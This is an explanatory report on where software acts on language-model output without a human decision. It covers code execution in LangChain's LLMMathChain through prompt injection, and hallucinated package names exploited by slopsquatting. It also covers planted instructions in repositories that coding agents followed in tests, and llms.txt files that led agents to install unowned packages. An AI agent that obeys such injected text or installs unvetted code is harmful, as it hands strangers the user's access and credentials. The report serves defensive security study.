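# Where Model-Generated Text Is Executed Without a Human Decision

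## How text becomes action without anyone choosing it

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text and computes a continuation, one word or fragment of a word at a time. The continuation may be a letter, a recipe, a line of program code or a spreadsheet formula, but it is only text and does nothing by itself. A command to delete a folder, for example, has no effect until a person or a piece of software passes it to an interpreter, a program that reads instructions and carries them out.

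Much everyday software does this kind of interpreting. A spreadsheet calculates whatever looks like a formula. A package manager, which programmers use to fetch reusable code, downloads the package whose name it receives and may also run the package's install script. Chat windows load images from the addresses in a message, and build systems run the scripts they find in a project. Such a program is an *implicit actuator*, meaning that it routinely acts on text without anyone deciding about that particular text. For decades the text came mostly from people, or from programs that people had written line by line. When a language model supplies the text, the software can delete a file or message a stranger without anyone having chosen that action.

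Some systems connect text to action on purpose. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps using tools, such as a file editor or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). The model still only writes text, and the surrounding software runs the tools. The programming blog vgel.me explains the mechanism with an early example in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, appeared to run Python code. The software lists the available tools in the model's input, along with a notation for requesting them. When that notation appears in the output, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the input and lets the model continue. After a few rounds, the input contains web pages, files and error messages that no person has looked at, and the model's next command depends on them.

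### Three situations without a real decision

In the simplest case, software acts on the text it receives without anyone's approval, and the user learns of it afterwards, if at all. A chat window that loads an image works this way.

In other cases, someone has given standing permission for a whole class of actions. A programmer tells an agent that it may run tests without asking, or a company sets its servers to build every code change that arrives. The person may have given this permission weeks earlier, and it may well cover actions they didn't have in mind.

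Sometimes a person approves each request individually, but the request does not show everything that will happen. For example, a person may approve installing a project's dependencies based on a screen that omits the code those dependencies will run when installed.

Standing permission, as used here, comes from the user or operator of a system, who can also withdraw it. A programmer's choice to make spreadsheets calculate formulas doesn't count, because the programmer does not own the files at stake and had no particular text in mind. This distinction matters when choosing a repair. A confirmation gate, a step at which a person must approve an action before it happens, adds a decision where there was none. It does little for someone who already approves requests without seeing their effect.

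### A calculator that ran programs

A small case from 2023 shows the whole path from text to action. LangChain is an open-source library for connecting language models to other software, and its ready-made connections are called chains. Models at the time were poor at arithmetic, so one chain, LLMMathChain, had the model write out the calculation and the computer carry it out.

Both the idea and the warning about it predate the chain. In September 2022 the Twitter user goodside (2022) published a prompt that made GPT-3 answer mathematical questions using Python. As the post spread, goodside warned that the prompt "will gladly delete your hard drive if asked" and asked people not to try it outside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach.

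NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* describes how the chain worked. When a user asked for, say, the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers, the chain put the question into a fixed template that told the model to turn mathematical problems into Python code. The model returned a few lines of code, and the chain passed them to a Python function that runs any string as a program, without a person reviewing or approving them. The chain then gave the result to the user as the answer.

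The design relied on the template to confine the model to mathematics. But Python is a general programming language, and the function that adds six numbers can also open files or contact other computers. NVIDIA's red team, a group that attacks systems to find their flaws, replaced the mathematical question with an instruction to copy out some code. The model copied the code, and the chain ran it. The code only displayed the contents of a file, but NVIDIA notes that nearly any other Python code would also have run, so anyone who could type a question could in effect program the machine.

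Several people found the flaw independently. The first public report reached LangChain on 30 January 2023, and two more followed in February. At the end of March, NVIDIA requested an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, citing the flaw's severity and the lack of an immediate fix. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), published on 5 April, lists LangChain versions up to 0.0.131 as affected. The flaw received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

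LangChain had closed off the attack by version 0.0.141. Later versions handed calculations to NumExpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) records a second flaw, published that September, that again let an attacker run arbitrary code, this time through NumExpr's evaluation function. Replacing a general interpreter with a narrower one is sound practice, but NumExpr itself passed its input to Python's own evaluator, according to its *Release Notes*. Its developers had noticed that many projects were passing it text from users, and in version 2.8.5 they added a filter that rejects suspicious expressions. The filter also rejected legitimate input, including some numbers in scientific notation, so the next two releases loosened it, and one of them added a setting that turns it off. LangChain's own patch, in version 0.0.308, made NumExpr an optional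 component.

The case is good evidence of a mechanism but offers little evidence of harm. Faster.cz's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) reproduces an official assessment from February 2025 that lists the technical impact as "total" and exploitation as "none". NVIDIA says that these chains seem to have served largely as examples of what the library could do, and that only services using them were at risk.

Database queries follow the same pattern. Another LangChain component, SQLDatabaseChain, had the model translate a question into SQL, the language used to query databases, and then ran the query. NVIDIA's team took control of that component too. Pedro and colleagues (2025) examined variants of this attack, which they call prompt-to-SQL injection, in web applications built on LangChain and LlamaIndex, a similar library. An attack doesn't require trickery. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry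 in a widely used list of risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes a user who simply asks a chat feature for a query that deletes every table, which succeeds if nothing checks the query.

It is harder to establish how common such flaws are. For *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,888 published vulnerabilities in open-source AI components. Five researchers checked them by hand and found that only 41 required a language model for an attack. Of those, 20 involved running generated code or expressions, as LLMMathChain did, 7 involved generated database queries, 7 involved an agent's choice or use of tools, 4 involved the display of output, and 3 involved the way a program parsed it. Just over half of the 41 had the highest severity rating. The count is probably low because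 the researchers left out cases with thin evidence and looked only at open-source components from one bug-bounty platform. They also counted only flaws that an attacker could exploit, so the figures exclude damage from model errors that involve no attack.

### Error and injection

Harmful text comes about in two ways, one of which is model error, where nobody intends any harm. The model writes a command with the wrong folder in it, or gives the name of a software package that does not exist (a hallucinated package name). If a person reads the output, the mistake is only a wrong answer. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary of the list's latest edition, gives the example of an assistant that files a critical ticket about a flaw it has made up, which takes up three hours of an engineer's time. If the assistant had write access to live systems, the same kind of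 mistake could change them directly.

In prompt injection, somebody does intend the result. The term usually means hiding instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page, a file or another program's reply, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. OWASP also counts instructions that users type themselves. By that definition the attack on LLMMathChain was an injection, because the questioner overrode the developer's template. The hidden kind is worse for an ordinary user, who asks for something harmless and has a stranger's instructions carried out with the user's access rights.

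Injection works because a model receives instructions and material in a single stream. NVIDIA describes this as a failure to separate control from data. Databases avoid a similar problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the values separately so that a customer's name is never run as a command. Respan (2026), a vendor of testing tools, points out that a model has no equivalent boundary, because the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved document all arrive in the same form. Training and filters may lower the success rate of attacks, but the current advice is to plan for these defences to fail. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* puts it as "Assume prompt injection". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP also recommends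 that developers expect the model's defences to fail and limit what its output can reach.

An implicit actuator handles text the same way regardless of its origin, so a deletion command has the same effect whether it came from a mistake or an attacker. A defence that looks only for attackers will therefore miss the mistakes. Attackers can also choose their timing and wording and try repeatedly, so a low rate of accidental errors gives little assurance against them.

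### How the security catalogues class the problem

OWASP defines Improper Output Handling as failing to adequately check and clean a model's output before passing it to other components. Its examples include output that goes straight into a shell, database queries that run as written and web code that a browser executes. OWASP separates this from overreliance, the broader habit of trusting a model's answers too much. A program can execute a model's output even if the program's owner doesn't trust what the model writes.

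The latest edition of the list, which OWASP (2026) tested against thousands of recorded incidents, moved the entry from fifth place to tenth. The entry's scope also grew, and according to Invicti it now covers terminals that interpret control codes and chat programs that fetch outside resources automatically. The lower rank is weak evidence of how often the failure occurs, because a vote among practitioners accounts for three quarters of the ranking and the incident record for one quarter.

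Neighbouring entries cover other parts of the same chain of events. According to Respan, Prompt Injection concerns what goes into the model, Misinformation concerns incorrect output, and Improper Output Handling concerns the unsafe use of output, whether or not it is correct. Excessive Agency, now third on the list, concerns systems with more functions, permissions or autonomy than their task needs. LLMMathChain falls under several of these entries, because injection produced the code and careless output handling allowed it to run.

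Security specialists disagree about how new these flaws are. MITRE's *CWE-1426*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, covers the failure to validate a generative model's output, but MITRE discourages analysts from filing real flaws under it. Where output goes directly to a component that executes code, MITRE prefers the old label, code injection. It notes that many "prompt injection" flaws look like ordinary injection in which the dangerous input arrives through a model. Ma and colleagues argue that their 41 cases are more than conventional injection bugs, because the model's output or decisions affect other components in distinctive ways. MITRE's view is more useful to a programmer repairing LLMMathChain, since the fix was the familiar one of not executing untrusted text. It fits model error less well, because ordinary injection requires an attacker and a model can write a destructive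 command in reply to an honest request.

### Five questions for comparing cases

The danger of each path from text to action depends on details that these categories leave out. Five questions cover those details, and LLMMathChain is the first example.

1. Who can influence the text? For the calculator, it was anyone who could type a question. For an agent that reads web pages or shared code, it is also the author of every page and file it opens. NVIDIA's rule is to treat output as under the control of anyone who could get text into the model's input.

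2. What triggers the action? It may be a click, the opening of a folder or the arrival of a file. In LLMMathChain the model's reply was enough.

3. What rights does the acting program have? A model on its own can delete nothing. A weakness entry that the vulnerability database GCVE carries calls the consequences of prompt injection "entirely contextual", dependent on the system around the model. The calculator's code ran with full access to a Python interpreter on the application's side, far more than arithmetic requires. NVIDIA recommends running each such call with the lowest privileges held by anyone who contributed to the input.

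4. What does a person see, and when? The questioner saw a result after the code had run. The operator of the service saw a log entry at best. Somebody who reads the actual text beforehand can still stop it.

5. Can anyone undo the action? *Generative AI Models* (2024), a report on risks for industry and public authorities, describes a mathematics application much like LangChain's and imagines an attacker using it either to encrypt a connected database or to obtain its contents. A good backup repairs the encryption. Exfiltration, the sending of private data to an outsider, is permanent, because no one can make the recipient forget what the database held.

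## Package names that models invent

LLMMathChain ran code that the model had written, whereas with a package manager the model supplies only a name, and the code comes from whoever registered it. A hallucinated package name usually just causes an error message, because the registry has no such package. Once someone registers the name, however, the package manager installs their package. Slopsquatting is registering such names to catch the installations that models set off. According to a note in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026), Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word and Andrew Nesbitt spread it on Mastodon.

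### From a name to running code

Python packages mostly come from the registry PyPI, and JavaScript packages from npm, which is also the name of the package manager that goes with it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, puts the number of registered names at about 857,000 on PyPI and 4.2 million on npm. Anyone with an email address can add another, and neither registry reviews a first upload. An installation then goes through these steps:

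1. The package manager looks up the name in the registry. It gets whatever stands under that name, or an error if nothing does. The registry has no information about which package the programmer had in mind.
2. It picks a version, normally the newest one that fits the project, and downloads the files.
3. It reads the package's own list of dependencies and repeats the process for each of them, so a single name can bring in many packages that nobody typed.
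4. It may run the package's install script, for instance to compile part of the package for the machine at hand. Python has a counterpart in the build scripts of packages that arrive as source code. These scripts have the same access to the machine as the user who started the installation.
5. Later, the programmer's own code imports the package, meaning that it loads the package for use. The package's main file runs at that moment, even if the program never calls any of its functions.

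A model can write a name into an install command, a list of dependencies or an import statement. Import statements cause extra confusion in Python because the name in the code often differs from the name in the registry. For example, code that imports `cv2` needs the package `opencv-python`. Anyone who reacts to a failed import by installing the import name gets whatever PyPI holds under that name, which may be a different project.

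In a chat, a programmer has to copy the install command and run it. This is a weak check, but an unfamiliar name may prompt the programmer to look up the package first. When an agent has a shell and standing permission to install packages, it writes the command and the surrounding software runs it, so the person may see only a log line recording that the dependencies were installed. If the command fails, the error message goes into the model's input, and the model can respond with another name without involving the person. An approval step adds little if the request shows only the package's name.

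### How often models invent names

The usual point of comparison is a study by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, who had 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024 write 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages in commercial models' answers and 21.7% of those in open models' answers did not exist. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

Those rates no longer hold, at least for the stronger models. Churilov, an independent researcher, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. Each model received 39,969 programming tasks, half for Python and half for JavaScript. About half came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the rest. Churilov extracted the package names from 199,840 answers and checked them against the live registries in two rounds at least twelve hours apart, using two methods per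 registry. A name counted as invented if no such package existed when the model produced it. The fourth version of the study, from November 2026, replaces all the figures in the first three.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented name | Prompts without usable code in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
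| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

An answer that mentions ten packages, one of them invented, counts as one invention in ten mentions for the per-mention rate and as one affected answer for the per-answer rate. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest per-mention rate and the lowest per-answer rate, largely because it returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts.

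Counted by mentions, all five models invent names at rates between those of the earlier study's best model (3.59%) and its commercial average. The rates for commercial models have barely changed, while DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, has caught up with them. Every model invented more names in Python than in JavaScript. Model-written tasks led to invented names about twice as often as Stack Overflow questions did, so the choice of prompts affects the rate about as much as the choice of model.

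All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. More than half are one character away from a real package's name. Churilov suggests that tutorials often refer to a package informally, and that every company trains its models on the same tutorials. Models also extend naming patterns to cases where they don't hold. A shared name is valuable to an attacker because one registration can reach the users of several companies' models. An attacker can't register all of the names, though. Four of the npm names are in a namespace that belongs to the Ember project, and PyPI's security team reported that its rules left 41 names on an earlier version of the list open to registration.

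Some features of the test probably lowered the rates. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, and Churilov's software missed several ways of listing dependencies. GPT-5.4-mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting, which makes its results hard to compare with the others. The largest limitation for this report is that the models answered from memory, and Churilov did not test agents that can search the web or query a registry before installing packages.

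### How often an invented name leads somewhere

Churilov collected 2,282 different invented names. By 7 November, about six months after the test, 25 of them had been registered as packages. One package contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Some of those may belong to researchers or to companies that reserve names as a precaution.

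The models also produced at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the test, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. The registries had already removed these packages, but the results show that models still send users to names that attackers have used. The attackers weren't necessarily targeting models, since a name close to a real one also catches people's typing errors.

An accident let Churilov test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent the list of shared names privately to PyPI and to Socket, a security company, and the next day uploaded it by mistake to a public repository, where it stayed until November. In the main comparison, none of 87 published names had been registered, compared with 2 of 101 similar unpublished names. Publication had no detectable effect, but the test was weak because people downloaded the archive containing the list only 20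 times, and the groups were so small that the study could reliably detect only an increase in the registration rate from about 1% to about 10.5% or more.

These figures allow a rough estimate of a user's exposure. Suppose that programmers send 1,000 coding requests to one of the five models. Between 2.15% and 3.39% of the answers will contain an invented name, which makes 21.5 to 33.9 answers. About 1.1% of the invented names (25 of 2,282) had an owner six months later. If all names were equally common and each affected answer contained just one, the number of answers naming a newly registered package would lie between

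1,000 × 0.0215 × 0.011 ≈ 0.24

and

1,000 × 0.0339 × 0.011 ≈ 0.37.

That is about one request in every 2,700 to 4,200. A company whose programmers and agents send 50,000 requests a day would get 12 to 19 such answers daily.

Some invented names are far more common than others, so the assumption that they are equally common is wrong. The 104 shared names are less than 5% of the distinct names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. Shared names appeared an average of 26 times each in the whole test, and the others fewer than twice. An attacker who registers one shared name can therefore expect about as much traffic as from fifteen of the others, and registering a few well-chosen names would raise the estimate considerably.

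Other considerations lower the estimate. A registered name is not necessarily malicious, and if only the one confirmed case among the 25 were malware, the estimate would shrink by a factor of 25. A programmer may also notice the name or never run the code, so not every answer leads to an installation. The calculation suggests that accidental contact with a squatted name is rare per request but not negligible for a large organisation.

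### Agents that search, and names that users supply

The little evidence on agents suggests that they invent considerably fewer package names when they can look things up. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting*, a security vendor's study, compared bare models with coding agents on web-development tasks. Agents with web search invented about half as many package names as the bare models, and an agent that could query live sources for each dependency invented fewer still, but not zero. The researchers ran the agents by hand and only on the ten tasks where the bare models had done worst, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

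Spira, Cohen and colleagues measured the effect of search more thoroughly in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (July 2026). They studied code repositories and agent skills, which are bundles of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. The study does not cover packages, but the mistake is similar. A repository's address on GitHub, the largest host for shared code, includes its owner's name. When users ask an agent to clone a repository (copy it to their machine), they tend to give only the project's name, so the model has to fill in the owner.

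Working from memory, six models gave the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers about ten popular projects from 2025, compared with 0.9% for five famous older projects. The researchers attribute the gap to training data, since most of the newer projects appeared after the models' training ended. In a separate experiment, they tested Cursor CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. It found the right address in 93.4% of the 939 runs in which it searched the web first, but was wrong in 99.1% of the 442 runs without a search. Whether it searched depended on the model and the phrasing of the request, so a user could not rely on it to do so.

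The team calls the deliberate use of such errors "HalluSquatting". To test it, they registered one wrong address that several models tended to produce and put a harmless copy of the real project there. Then, on their own test machines, they replaced parts of the copy with instructions that imitated an attack. The planted instructions took effect in 20% to 65% of trials across six coding assistants. The attack takes one more step than a package installation because cloning only copies files. It succeeds when the agent reads the project's documentation and follows the instructions in it.

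Rates were even higher for skills. In one experiment, 127 of 140 installation requests led to a name that anyone could have registered. But the researchers had picked the 14 skills because their names were easy to get wrong, so the result is weak evidence about the average skill.

The companies' replies show how easily a problem like this can be left with no one responsible for it. GitHub answered that letting people create repositories under unclaimed names is expected behaviour, and that the risk comes from models and agents. Anthropic's and OpenAI's security programmes exclude most reports about what a model writes, and Cursor's excludes prompt injection. Google passed the report to a product team. ClawHub, the marketplace for the skills, accepted that invented names are a supply-chain risk and said it was considering reserving the riskiest ones.

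A false name can also come from the user, who may have found it in an old note or another model's answer. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models impossible requests, some involving nonexistent packages. The largest model, DeepSeek V3.2, wrote code for all 22 of the nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages it was asked about instead of pointing out that they did not exist. The same model invented 4.80% of its package mentions in Churilov's test. Larger models were much better than small ones at recognising mathematically impossible tasks, but only moderately better at recognising made-up software. Two thirds of all fabricated answers carried no warning. False names also spread when people copy whole projects. According to Aikido, the false name react-codeshift had reached 237 repositories this way before a researcher claimed it.

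### The npm campaign of August 2026

In early August 2026 an attacker published more than 700 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, the original research, lists 788 of them. A second analysis, Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026), counts 846 components.

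The packages that OpenSourceMalware examined had no install script. Programmers who followed the documentation would import the package in the ordinary way, which started a hidden helper file. The helper identified the operating system, downloaded a matching program and ran it in the background. Sonatype writes that the code ran when someone installed or imported a package, but OpenSourceMalware traces the sequence file by file and reports that it started at import.

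The original research calls this slopsquatting in its title, but its text says only that the names "appear" to be slopsquatted or randomly generated, and it reports no test in which a model produced any of them. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the same sentence from Paul McCarty, one of the OpenSourceMalware researchers. Sonatype does not mention hallucination. It describes names that a program seems to have assembled from recurring parts, such as "bnpl", short for "buy now, pay later".

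Dependency confusion could also explain the names. In this kind of attack, someone guesses the names of a company's internal packages and publishes packages with the same names on a public registry. A very high version number makes the package manager prefer the public copy. Sonatype's *Inside a 176-Package npm Campaign Built to Beat Your Internal Dependencies* (2026) described such an attack in May, with many packages at version 99.99.99. Many of the August packages had version numbers beginning with 35, and OpenSourceMalware noticed a focus on Russian banks and mobile payments. Names that look like one company's internal components would suit such an attack, although neither analysis establishes that this was the plan.

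In Churilov's data, the five models had invented 536 different npm names in April, and only three of them had an owner by November. The August campaign can therefore have covered at most a few of the names in that sample. An attacker could have collected names from other models or from prompts about payments, so the campaign may still have targeted hallucinated names, but that claim remains unproved. The label also seems to be spreading to other kinds of attack. Fixed Intel's *New PhantomRaven NPM attack wave steals dev data via 88 packages* (2026), a repost of a news report, applies it to packages that imitate established projects, a technique attackers used long before language models wrote code.

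The campaign shows what an attacker could deliver through a squatted package name, even if no model ever produced any of the names it used. The malware had the same access as the program that imported it, which on a programmer's machine often includes the keys to code repositories and cloud services. Uninstalling the package doesn't stop malware that is already running as a separate process. Sonatype advises treating the whole machine as compromised, cleaning or rebuilding it, and then replacing every credential it held. These steps remove the intruder's access but can't undo the theft of data already sent out.

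### What the defences stop

An existence check, in which software queries the registry to see whether a package exists before using its name, helps keep invented names out of code and documentation, where they could remain until somebody registers them. Dasu and colleagues recommend the check for models of every size. It adds almost no security at the moment of installation, because installing a nonexistent package fails anyway, and if an attacker has registered the name, the check succeeds.

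In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) ran 300 prompts, mainly through a small Llama model. Many of the prompts were designed to make the model invent package names. Their detector flagged 179 package recommendations, and half of the flagged names already existed on PyPI, so a lookup that only checked whether a name existed would have missed them. Those names were not necessarily traps. `pil`, which is how Python code refers to the image library Pillow, accounts for 36 of the roughly 90 flags in that half. The detector caught the existing names by using registry information, chiefly the number of maintainers and whether the package links to a GitHub page. These signals are useful for now, but an attacker can easily fake a link.

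A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, along with a fingerprint of its contents, so that later installations fetch the same files. Kochan, in *pnpm 11.0*, describes a command in pnpm, an alternative package manager for JavaScript, that deletes the installed packages and reinstalls strictly from the lockfile. A build server that works this way will not pick up a new package name on its own. But if an agent adds a squatted package to the project, the lockfile records that package too, and later installations fetch the attacker's code. Protection then depends on somebody reviewing changes to the lockfile, where the new name is visible.

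Package managers have recently begun to block install scripts. GitHub, which owns npm, announced in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) that npm 12, planned for July 2026, would run a dependency's install scripts only if the project explicitly allows them. The block also covers packages that trigger compilation without a script of their own (npm, 2026). pnpm 11 keeps a similar list of packages that may run build scripts. Both changes remove step 4 of an installation for unknown packages, so that installing one is not enough by itself to lose control of a machine.

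Neither would have stopped the August campaign, whose code did not run until step 5. In July, attackers compromised the npm packages of AsyncAPI, a widely used project, with code that also ran on import (Microsoft, 2026). An agent offers little protection against this, because it usually installs a package to run code that imports it, often within seconds. The list of permitted scripts also needs guarding, because pnpm 11 lets a program add to it without an interactive prompt. An agent with unrestricted shell access could therefore approve a script that the block was meant to stop.

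A waiting period applies to step 2. Since version 11, pnpm has ignored package releases less than a day old by default, though a stricter form of the rule is off by default. A day gives security researchers time to spot a conspicuous attack, such as one involving 700 packages in 48 hours. The delay is less effective against slopsquatting because models keep producing the same names, so the attacker has no reason to hurry. A package that hardly anyone downloads may go unnoticed for months before an agent requests it.

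Constrained decoding restricts which names a model can write as it generates them. A language model scores every possible next word fragment and picks among the high scores. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that detects a Python install command in the output, then blocks every fragment that could not lead to a name on a given list. The program lets the name end only when it matches an entry in full. In tests with five small open models, invented names after install commands fell to zero. The models took 7% to 28% longer to answer, and their scores on a standard programming test did not change. In earlier work, retraining one model to avoid invented names had cut its score on that test from 72.6% to 45.7%.

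The result covers only install commands for Python packages in chat answers. Liu and colleagues did not test dependency files, build configurations or agents. The method requires access to the model's internal scores, which users of commercial models don't normally have, and it can push a model towards a real but wrong package. Most importantly, the guarantee depends on the list. If the list is a copy of the whole registry, it will include a squatted name once the attacker has registered it and someone has updated the copy. Liu and colleagues also allow for a custom list. If a company includes only packages it has approved, the list becomes an allowlist, and an attacker can't add a name to it by registering a package.

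## Instruction files that send agents to unowned code

A wrong package name can also come from a file written for agents to read. The model then copies the name from a source it has good reason to use, such as a software company's own documentation, rather than inventing it. Even if nobody has tampered with the file, a stranger can claim a package or web address in it that has no owner.

### Files written for agents

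An llms.txt file is a short guide to a website for language models. It contains the project's name as a heading, a one-paragraph summary, and lists of links with short descriptions (ai.rud.is, 2026). A companion file, llms-full.txt, holds the full text of the linked pages. The format is a proposal that no standards body has endorsed. Its name resembles robots.txt, the file in which websites ask search engines to stay away from certain pages, but Common Crawl, which archives the web, points out that llms.txt neither permits nor forbids anything.

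specification.website's *llms.txt* explains that the file saves a model from working through menus, adverts and scripts. In MathWorks' *Find the "llms.txt" for documentation or on a website for better context*, a user recommends pointing OpenAI's coding agent Codex at the file because even the latest models have outdated knowledge of software that changes often.

A skill file tells an agent how to do one kind of task, such as modernising an old web application. It is mostly prose, often with commands ready to run. Eriksen argues in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that people skim these files as they would documentation, although an agent treats them as instructions to carry out. Users add skills for the agent to follow, unlike llms.txt, which website owners offer as reference material.

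### From a sentence to an install command

Suppose that a programmer asks a coding agent to add a vendor's login service to an application.

1. The agent fetches the vendor's documentation, perhaps starting with llms.txt, and the surrounding software adds the text to the model's input.
2. The text contains a sentence about installing the vendor's tool first, followed by an install command.
3. The model treats this as the next step of its task and requests the command. The installation then proceeds as it would for a name that the model had invented.

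With a skill file, the process starts at step 2, because the file is already on the user's machine.

Some documentation skips the separate installation and uses npx, a program that comes with npm and runs a tool by name. If the tool is not on the machine, npx fetches the package of that name from the registry and runs it. This can go wrong even when the documentation describes the tool accurately, because a tool and the package that contains it may have different names. Other instructions download a script from a web address and run it directly in a shell. In that case, the owner of the address decides what runs, and no package registry is involved.

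### The llms.txt experiment

In August 2026 Alon Hertz and colleagues reported how often such references point to packages or domains that nobody has registered. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* names their company as Pandex. They collected llms.txt and llms-full.txt files from 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology companies and members of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, 120 of the 8,265 files contained at least one such reference. Each was on a different domain, so the problem affected 1.9% of the domains.

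Press accounts give other totals, mostly because they count other things. Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, reports that the 120 files contained 227 install commands. 三村 (2026), in the Japanese summary *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク*, counts more than 237 package names, domains and subdomains that a stranger could have claimed. These figures are compatible, because one file can contain several commands and an instruction can point to an unowned domain without installing a package. Tom's Hardware and 三村 also both give the total number of files as 8,565, which is a real discrepancy. One of the two totals may be a mistake, but the share of faulty files is about 1.4% or 1.5% either way.

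The researchers then registered a handful of the free names and published harmless packages under them that did nothing except contact the researchers' server when installed. The first response came within four minutes, from what Hertz identified as a Fortune 500 company, and a second such company followed within the hour. A few dozen more responses arrived later, some from other Fortune 500 companies and some from startups. The number of separate companies may be lower, since one company could account for several responses.

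The packages also recorded the chain of programs that led to each installation, and these records implicated Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent. This is much better evidence than a download count, because new packages attract automatic copying and security scans. Eriksen says a new package usually gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day without any real user. A routine scan is an unlikely explanation when the chain includes a coding agent. However, Schneier says only that agents were involved, not in how many of the installations.

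The records also don't show whether a person approved the installation, because the agent's program starts the package manager either way. Hertz told an interviewer that agents don't question vendors' documentation and "neither do the humans supervising them", but the experiment did not measure what the humans saw or did.

It is also unclear where the agent found the name, because a chain of programs does not include the document that the model had read. Since llms-full.txt reproduces a site's ordinary pages, the same faulty command may well appear on those pages too. There is some reason to suspect that the agent read it there, because few llms.txt files seem to have any readers. Ahrefs' *97% of llms.txt Files Never Get Read (137,000 Sites Analyzed)* (2026), the largest study of their use, found that 28% of 137,210 domains published the file and that 97% of those files received no requests,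 according to Common Crawl's summary. That leaves roughly 1,150 files with a reader. If the same proportion held for Hertz's 120, only three or four would have had one. Files about software are probably read more often than average, since coding agents have a use for them, but the experiment is still stronger evidence that agents install what documentation tells them to than that they find those instructions in llms.txt.

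In laboratory tests, the team tried five configurations of leading models with two command-line agents. In some runs, the agents received only a vendor's name, found its official documentation on their own and installed an unregistered package mentioned there. This confirms that agents can follow the whole path, but it doesn't measure how often they do so outside the laboratory.

Nobody has established how many of the faulty references were written by a model, so the finding can't be used to measure hallucination. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists human error, renamed or abandoned packages, copying mistakes and hallucinated documentation as possible causes. Tom's Hardware adds packages that their makers haven't published yet.

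### A name that an attacker had already taken

During the survey, the researchers found a case in which a third party had already registered the unowned name. Clerk, a company that provides login services, had documentation that gave agents a command using a tool's name, but the package containing the tool had a different name. The third party had published a malicious npm package under the tool's name, and installing it sent information about the machine to an outsider. The command would have run the genuine tool on a machine that already had Clerk's package, but on any other machine npx would have fetched the malicious one. Clerk has since corrected the documentation to state which package the tool comes from.

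The case shows that the danger is real, but it doesn't establish that an agent installed the malicious package or that its publisher had agents in mind, since a person copying the command would have had the same result.

Hertz distinguishes this from prompt injection because the instruction can be written in good faith. A reader's comment on Schneier's post quotes Hertz as saying that "the danger comes later", when somebody claims the abandoned name. A filter that searches documents for hostile text would find nothing, because the instruction's wording stays the same after a stranger registers the package.

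### react-codeshift

In the react-codeshift case, a model clearly made up the name. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido had been searching npm's packages since July 2025 for npx commands that pointed to unpublished packages. In December he extended the search to GitHub, where react-codeshift kept turning up. The name merges those of two real tools for automatically rewriting code: jscodeshift, a general one from Facebook, and react-codemod, which the developers of the React web framework maintain.

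Eriksen traced it to a single commit (a recorded set of changes to a repository) from 17 October 2025. The commit added 47 model-written skills with no apparent human review, and at least two of them told agents to run react-codeshift. The commands included file paths that imitated those of genuine tools. By the time Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, it had reached 237 repositories. About a hundred were forks (complete copies of a project on GitHub) that kept the file in its original place. One user had copied it into more than thirty repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese. None of the repositories was a major project.

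These copies made the error look more widely confirmed than it was. An agent or programmer who searched GitHub for react-codeshift would have found hundreds of files using it that all came from the same unreviewed commit.

Evidence that agents acted on the files is weaker. After Eriksen published an empty package under the name, npm recorded about 74 downloads on the first day, then four, one, three, one and three. Downloads of an unused package normally fall to zero after the first day, so Eriksen attributes the later ones to agents following the skills. That is plausible, but it rests on twelve downloads over five days, and an empty package cannot record what started them. Some could have come from people or a late scan. Npm has no download figures for the months before, when the package did not exist.

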